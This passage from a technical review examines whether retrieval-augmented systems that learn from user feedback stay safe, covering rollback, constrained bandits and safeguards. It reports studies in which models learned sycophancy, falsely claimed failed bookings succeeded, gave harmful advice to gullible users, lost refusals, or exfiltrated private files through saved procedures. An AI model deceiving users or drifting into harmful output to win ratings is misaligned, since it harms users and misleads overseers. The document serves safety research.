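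The public results also rely on accurate labels. Adding 30% wrong labels at random lowered recall on PersonaMem-v2 by only 0.2 points. But when a language model supplied the labels for part of that benchmark, recall on questions asked before fell from 66.4% to 48.9%, and competing methods lost about as much. Only 17% of the chunks the model marked as useful were the right ones, and its mistakes were probably not random. On real click logs from a medical search engine, Movellan and colleagues found that BRAG+ performed roughly as well as an older method, LADER, when each reranked 20 candidates, and worse when each reranked 100.

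*RAG without Forgetting* (2026) also moves documents' embeddings, but towards text that a language model adds to the query. It limits the size of each update, which should reduce the damage from any single mistake.

### Undoing a bad update

All four methods keep the generator frozen. They differ in what they change and in how easily an operator could reverse it.

| Method | What changes | Signal | Takes effect | How to undo an update |
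|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Optimized RAG | Embeddings of tools or documents | Success or failure of the chosen item | Next query | Restore a saved copy |
| FLAIR | Ranking, through stored ratings | User ratings, generated questions | Next index refresh | Delete the rating |
| PatchRAG | Correction memory, and so the prompt | Corrected answers | Next query | Delete the correction |
| BRAG | Embeddings and ranking | Judgements of which chunk held the answer | Next daily update, as tested | Delete the label and recompute, or restore the original embedding |

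PatchRAG and FLAIR are the easiest to repair because each piece of feedback stays in a separate record that someone can find and delete. In Online-Optimized RAG, one interaction can shift every embedding, and later updates build on the result. Restoring an earlier copy of the embeddings removes a bad update, but also removes everything the system has learned since.

BRAG is in between. It stores each chunk's original embedding for this purpose and refits the keys every day from all the labelled queries, so deleting a bad label removes its effect on the keys at the next refit. The beliefs, however, are running totals, so an operator would have to recompute them from the remaining labels or wait for the error to fade.

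An operator can undo a bad update only after noticing it, and fast updates leave little time for that. A system that changes after every interaction also has no fixed version to put through a shadow test like DMA's. The operator could let the fast method update a copy, test the copy's refusals every hour or day, and release it only if they haven't got worse. This would lengthen the correction lag, which PatchRAG was designed to minimise, but an hour's delay would probably do little harm for most corrections to a warehouse manual.

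## Whether a system that learns from its users stays safe

No published study appears to measure a RAG system's harmful rate and over-refusal before and after it learns from its users. The closest evidence comes from chat models trained on user feedback and from agents that retrieve notes on their own past work. Learning has often weakened safeguards in these systems, sometimes without changing the model's weights. Bandit theory offers guarantees against this, but they require the system to observe harm, and people who ask for something harmful rarely report receiving it.

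### A limit on harm in every round

In round t, a user sends a query x_t, and the system chooses documents and an answer, possibly at random, according to its current policy π_t. Let f(x, π) be the expected usefulness of that choice and c(x, π) its expected harm, both between 0 and 1. The system should

maximise Σ f(x_t, π_t), subject to c(x_t, π_t) ≤ τ in every round t

where the operator sets the limit τ. After each round, the system gets bandit feedback on both the usefulness and the harm of its choice.

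*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) studies problems of this form. Its example is a clinical trial in which x describes a patient, the choice is a dose, and the harm is an adverse event. The limit applies to each patient, so the trial can't offset a dangerous dose for one patient with safe doses for others. A RAG operator likewise needs a limit that applies to each question. At the chemicals company from the section on filtering, 10 of 10,000 monthly questions are harmful, so the system could answer all ten and still meet a 1% limit on average harm.

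Two quantities measure how well a system does. Regret here is the usefulness lost compared with π*, the best policy that respects the limit:

Regret(T) = Σ [ f(x_t, π*) − f(x_t, π_t) ]

Constraint violation adds up the harm above the limit:

Violation(T) = Σ max( 0, c(x_t, π_t) − τ )

A system that refuses every question never violates the limit, but its regret grows with each legitimate question. Regret can be negative when a system ignores the limit, because it may then be more useful than any policy that stays within the limit.

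### What bandit algorithms guarantee

The oldest of these guarantees protects usefulness. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new web pages without ever falling more than 10% behind the revenue of its usual page. Their algorithm keeps a budget:

Z_t = (expected reward of all choices so far) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the default option and α is the tolerated loss. The algorithm tries a new option only if the budget would stay at or above zero even under a pessimistic estimate of that option's reward.

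Suppose a company's current ranker satisfies 60% of users and α is 0.1. Each round with this ranker adds 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 to the budget. An untested ranker might satisfy nobody, so one trial could use 0.54 of the budget, which takes nine ordinary rounds to build up. Trials use less of the budget as evidence for the new ranker accumulates. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to choices that depend on context, such as the user's query.

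A ranker that pleases users by getting them harmful answers would never use up this budget. Measuring safety instead of revenue wouldn't solve the problem, because the constraint is cumulative and a run of safe answers could offset a harmful one.

Other algorithms enforce the limit in every round. They start from an action that the operator knows to be safe and mix in uncertain ones. Suppose that τ is 1% and that the current ranker leads to harm in 0.1% of cases for some kind of request. For all the operator knows, a new ranker could cause harm every time. The system may then use the new one with probability p as long as

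0.001 · (1 − p) + 1 · p ≤ 0.01

which allows a p of about 0.9%. If later evidence shows that the new ranker causes harm in at most 5% of cases, p can rise to about 18%. The limit applies to the expected harm of the mixture, so an individual answer can still be harmful.

With high probability, the algorithm by Hu and colleagues respects the limit from the first round, and its regret grows roughly with √T, like the bound for Online-Optimized RAG. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, show how the price depends on the safe action. When usefulness and harm are linear functions of d features, their bound on regret is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

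( 1 + (1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀) ) · d · √T

where r₀ and c₀ are the safe action's usefulness and harm. For a refusal that is neither useful nor harmful, the factor in brackets is 101 with a limit of 1% and 1,001 with a limit of 0.1%. A stricter limit can therefore make learning much slower.

Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for this problem. A RAG system meets that requirement easily, because it can refuse.

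### Harm that nobody reports

The requirement to observe harm is much harder to meet. Doctors in a clinical trial can usually see an adverse event, but a person who receives a harmful answer from a RAG system may have wanted it, and a victim may never find out where the harm came from.

An operator could use a judge model to label the answers, but the theory assumes that errors in the harm signal average out, and a judge's errors may not. The classifiers in RAG-Safety-Bench disagreed so widely about fraud that a system with a 1% limit would have passed under one and failed under the other two.

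Harmful requests are also rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of them get a harmful answer, an operator needs about 300 harmful requests without one harmful answer. At ten a month, that would take the chemicals company two and a half years. Evidence from similar requests could shorten the wait, but Hu and colleagues assume that the function c never changes and that requests arrive independently from a fixed distribution. In practice, operators add documents and replace generators, and attackers change their wording when an attempt fails.

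User feedback can also make the system less safe. The following example is inferred from how these rankers learn, and its numbers are invented. Someone asks the warehouse assistant how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. The ranker can return either general safety leaflets or the table of incompatible chemicals. The generator answers harmfully 10% of the time with the leaflets and 60% of the time with the table, and otherwise refuses. The user upvotes harmful answers and downvotes refusals.

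If the ranker starts by choosing each option half the time, the harmful rate for such requests is

0.5 · 10% + 0.5 · 60% = 35%

The table earns six times as many upvotes, so the ranker learns to prefer it. Once it chooses the table 90% of the time, the rate is

0.1 · 10% + 0.9 · 60% = 55%

Satisfaction with these requests has also risen from 35% to 55%, and the generator's weights haven't changed. Feedback from honest employees would not correct the problem, because the table is the right document for their questions too.

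A few such votes may have little effect on a ranker that learns from all traffic at once. The risk is greater in a system like FLAIR, where a single upvote can put a document first.

A penalty for harm could reverse the incentive. If a judge detects a share d of harmful answers and the reward for each detected answer is reduced by λ, a harmful answer has an average reward of 1 − λd. For this average to be negative, λ must exceed 1.25 if the judge detects 80% of harmful answers, and 5 if it detects 20%. If the judge never detects a certain kind of harm, a penalty of any size has no effect on it.

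### What happened when models learned from users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

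Several checks before release might have caught the problem. Offline test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later, and on April 28 began a full rollback that took about a day.

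Several things changed at once in the GPT‑4o episode, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The failure was sycophancy rather than a loss of refusals, which OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered. But the weakness of the A/B test applies directly to RAG, because a system that learns to please users will probably pass a trial that measures whether they are pleased.

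In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users' harmful habits.

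Most real users would not reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

Mixing safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

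These results show that training on user ratings can produce harmful behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens, because the simulated users were designed to reward it. The experiments also trained the generator. A ranker that sees only the query and the documents can't single out gullible users, although it can learn to treat some topics differently.

Even very brief training can weaken a model's refusals. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, examined models that adjust their weights to each prompt before answering and then discard the change. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten answers was harmful. Adapting to the prompt alone, with no harmful training examples, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 17%.

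The effect was small or absent in the two largest models. Llama-3-70B went from 4% to at most 8%, or two more requests out of 50, and Qwen3-32B never rose above its original 2%. Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the method separately for these models, so the effect could be larger with better settings. The model resets after each answer, so this isn't deployment-time learning, but the results suggest that an operator who updates a generator's weights should retest its refusals even after a small update.

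### Learning with a frozen model

The RAG methods in the previous two sections don't change the generator's weights. The most similar systems that have been tested are agents that save notes on their work and retrieve them for later tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "memory misevolution" for what can go wrong when an agent stores highly rated interactions and uses them to guide new decisions.

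*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone makes an ordinary request for the standard scripts, and the agent sends out that person's files too.

The experiments covered 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all using one frozen model. Learning made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more likely to complete malicious ones in 17. In 15 combinations, harm also carried over to harmless tasks in a new session. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones during learning, average carry-over fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This fits the warehouse example, in which the damage also comes from learning from harmful requests that succeeded.

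A system that learns from its users can become less safe even when none of them are malicious. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent learn strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of them it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to treat the strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

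Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This is one run with ten test questions, but it shows that a system can change abruptly after a single piece of feedback.

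*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of biased feedback on nine models whose memory already contained misleading entries. Simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. By the third round, 87.8% of responses were unsafe with this feedback and 80.1% without it, so the feedback added about eight points to an already high rate. Comparing the first round with the third is less informative because each round used different questions. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on the advice questions rose from 50.5% to 66.7% even without memory.

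Accurate feedback can improve or worsen an agent's behavior. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from harmless tasks with correct reports of success or failure. After each stage, they froze the agents' memory and ran a fixed test of safety, privacy, fairness, truthfulness and robustness. With one standard learning method, GPT-5.2's combined score fell from 0.758 to 0.581 after tool-use tasks. With another method, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.753 to 0.815 after science questions.

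All of this evidence applies only partly to RAG. An agent's notes are often procedures to follow. PatchRAG's memory of corrected answers resembles such notes more than DMA's reordered documents do.

### Safeguards for live updates

There are good reasons to think that an operator can manage the risk. One follows from freezing the generator. If learning changes only which documents the generator receives, the harm for a request x can't exceed

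max c(x, D) over all lists D that the ranker could return

If the generator stays below the limit even with the worst list of documents, the ranker can learn from anyone without causing the system to exceed that limit. Before release, an operator can estimate how harmful the generator's output could get with such a list by giving it the documents that would help most with each harmful request.

Whether the system stays safe depends heavily on the generator. In an experiment by An and colleagues, one Mistral model responded unsafely about eleven times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the retrieved paragraphs included a harmful answer. The bound no longer holds once someone adds documents, and it doesn't cover PatchRAG, because PatchRAG's users write text that goes into the prompt.

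Researchers have tested parts of the other safeguards, but not on a RAG system that was learning from users.

| Safeguard | Closest test | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator | RAG systems such as DMA and PatchRAG | Harmful rate and over-refusal |
| Separate safety reward | SafeSearch, on a search agent | Learning after release |
| Staged release | DMA's shadow tests | Refusals |
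| Reversible memory | Mao and colleagues, on agents' saved skills | Document collections, user ratings |
| Fixed safety test after each update | Cheng and colleagues, on agents' memories | Document collections, user ratings |

Mao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a reversible memory, using their method, SafeEvolve. A model checks each new skill and deletes its unsafe steps, and the system later retires skills that lead to harm. A second version also tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks. If the repair fails, the system quarantines the original and can restore it later. The table gives results on harmless tasks in a new session, averaged over two learning methods. SecureClaw is a separate security tool that uses fixed rules.

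| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with quarantine | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Much of the improvement came from discarding skills that weren't useful. The fixed rules did about as well as SafeEvolve and left the agent more useful. Each figure covers only 150 tasks, so the gap between 4.0% and 5.3% is two tasks. None of these safeguards did much to stop the agents from carrying out openly malicious requests. The agents completed 44% of those requests without learning, 70% with it, and 66% with SafeEvolve.

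A separate evaluator of memories also helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Their method attaches a warning about possible risks to each stored experience. With it, GPT-5.2's score fell only from 0.762 to 0.728 after the tool-use tasks.

Running a fixed safety test after every update is probably the easiest of these safeguards to add to a RAG system, and it could be part of a shadow test like DMA's. It also avoids waiting for users to send harmful requests, which are rare. But the test has to be large enough to detect a change. With 300 harmful requests, a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 4% means only six more harmful answers, which could be chance. With 1,500 requests, the same rise means 30 more, about three standard errors.

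The operator should compare each version of the system with the original release as well as with the previous version. If every update adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate of harmful responses, each comparison with the previous version will show little change, but 50 updates will add 10 points. The test should also run the full pipeline with the current documents and memories, on both legitimate and harmful questions. It will still miss problems it doesn't measure, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy, so some of its questions should come from the topics on which users have recently given the most feedback.
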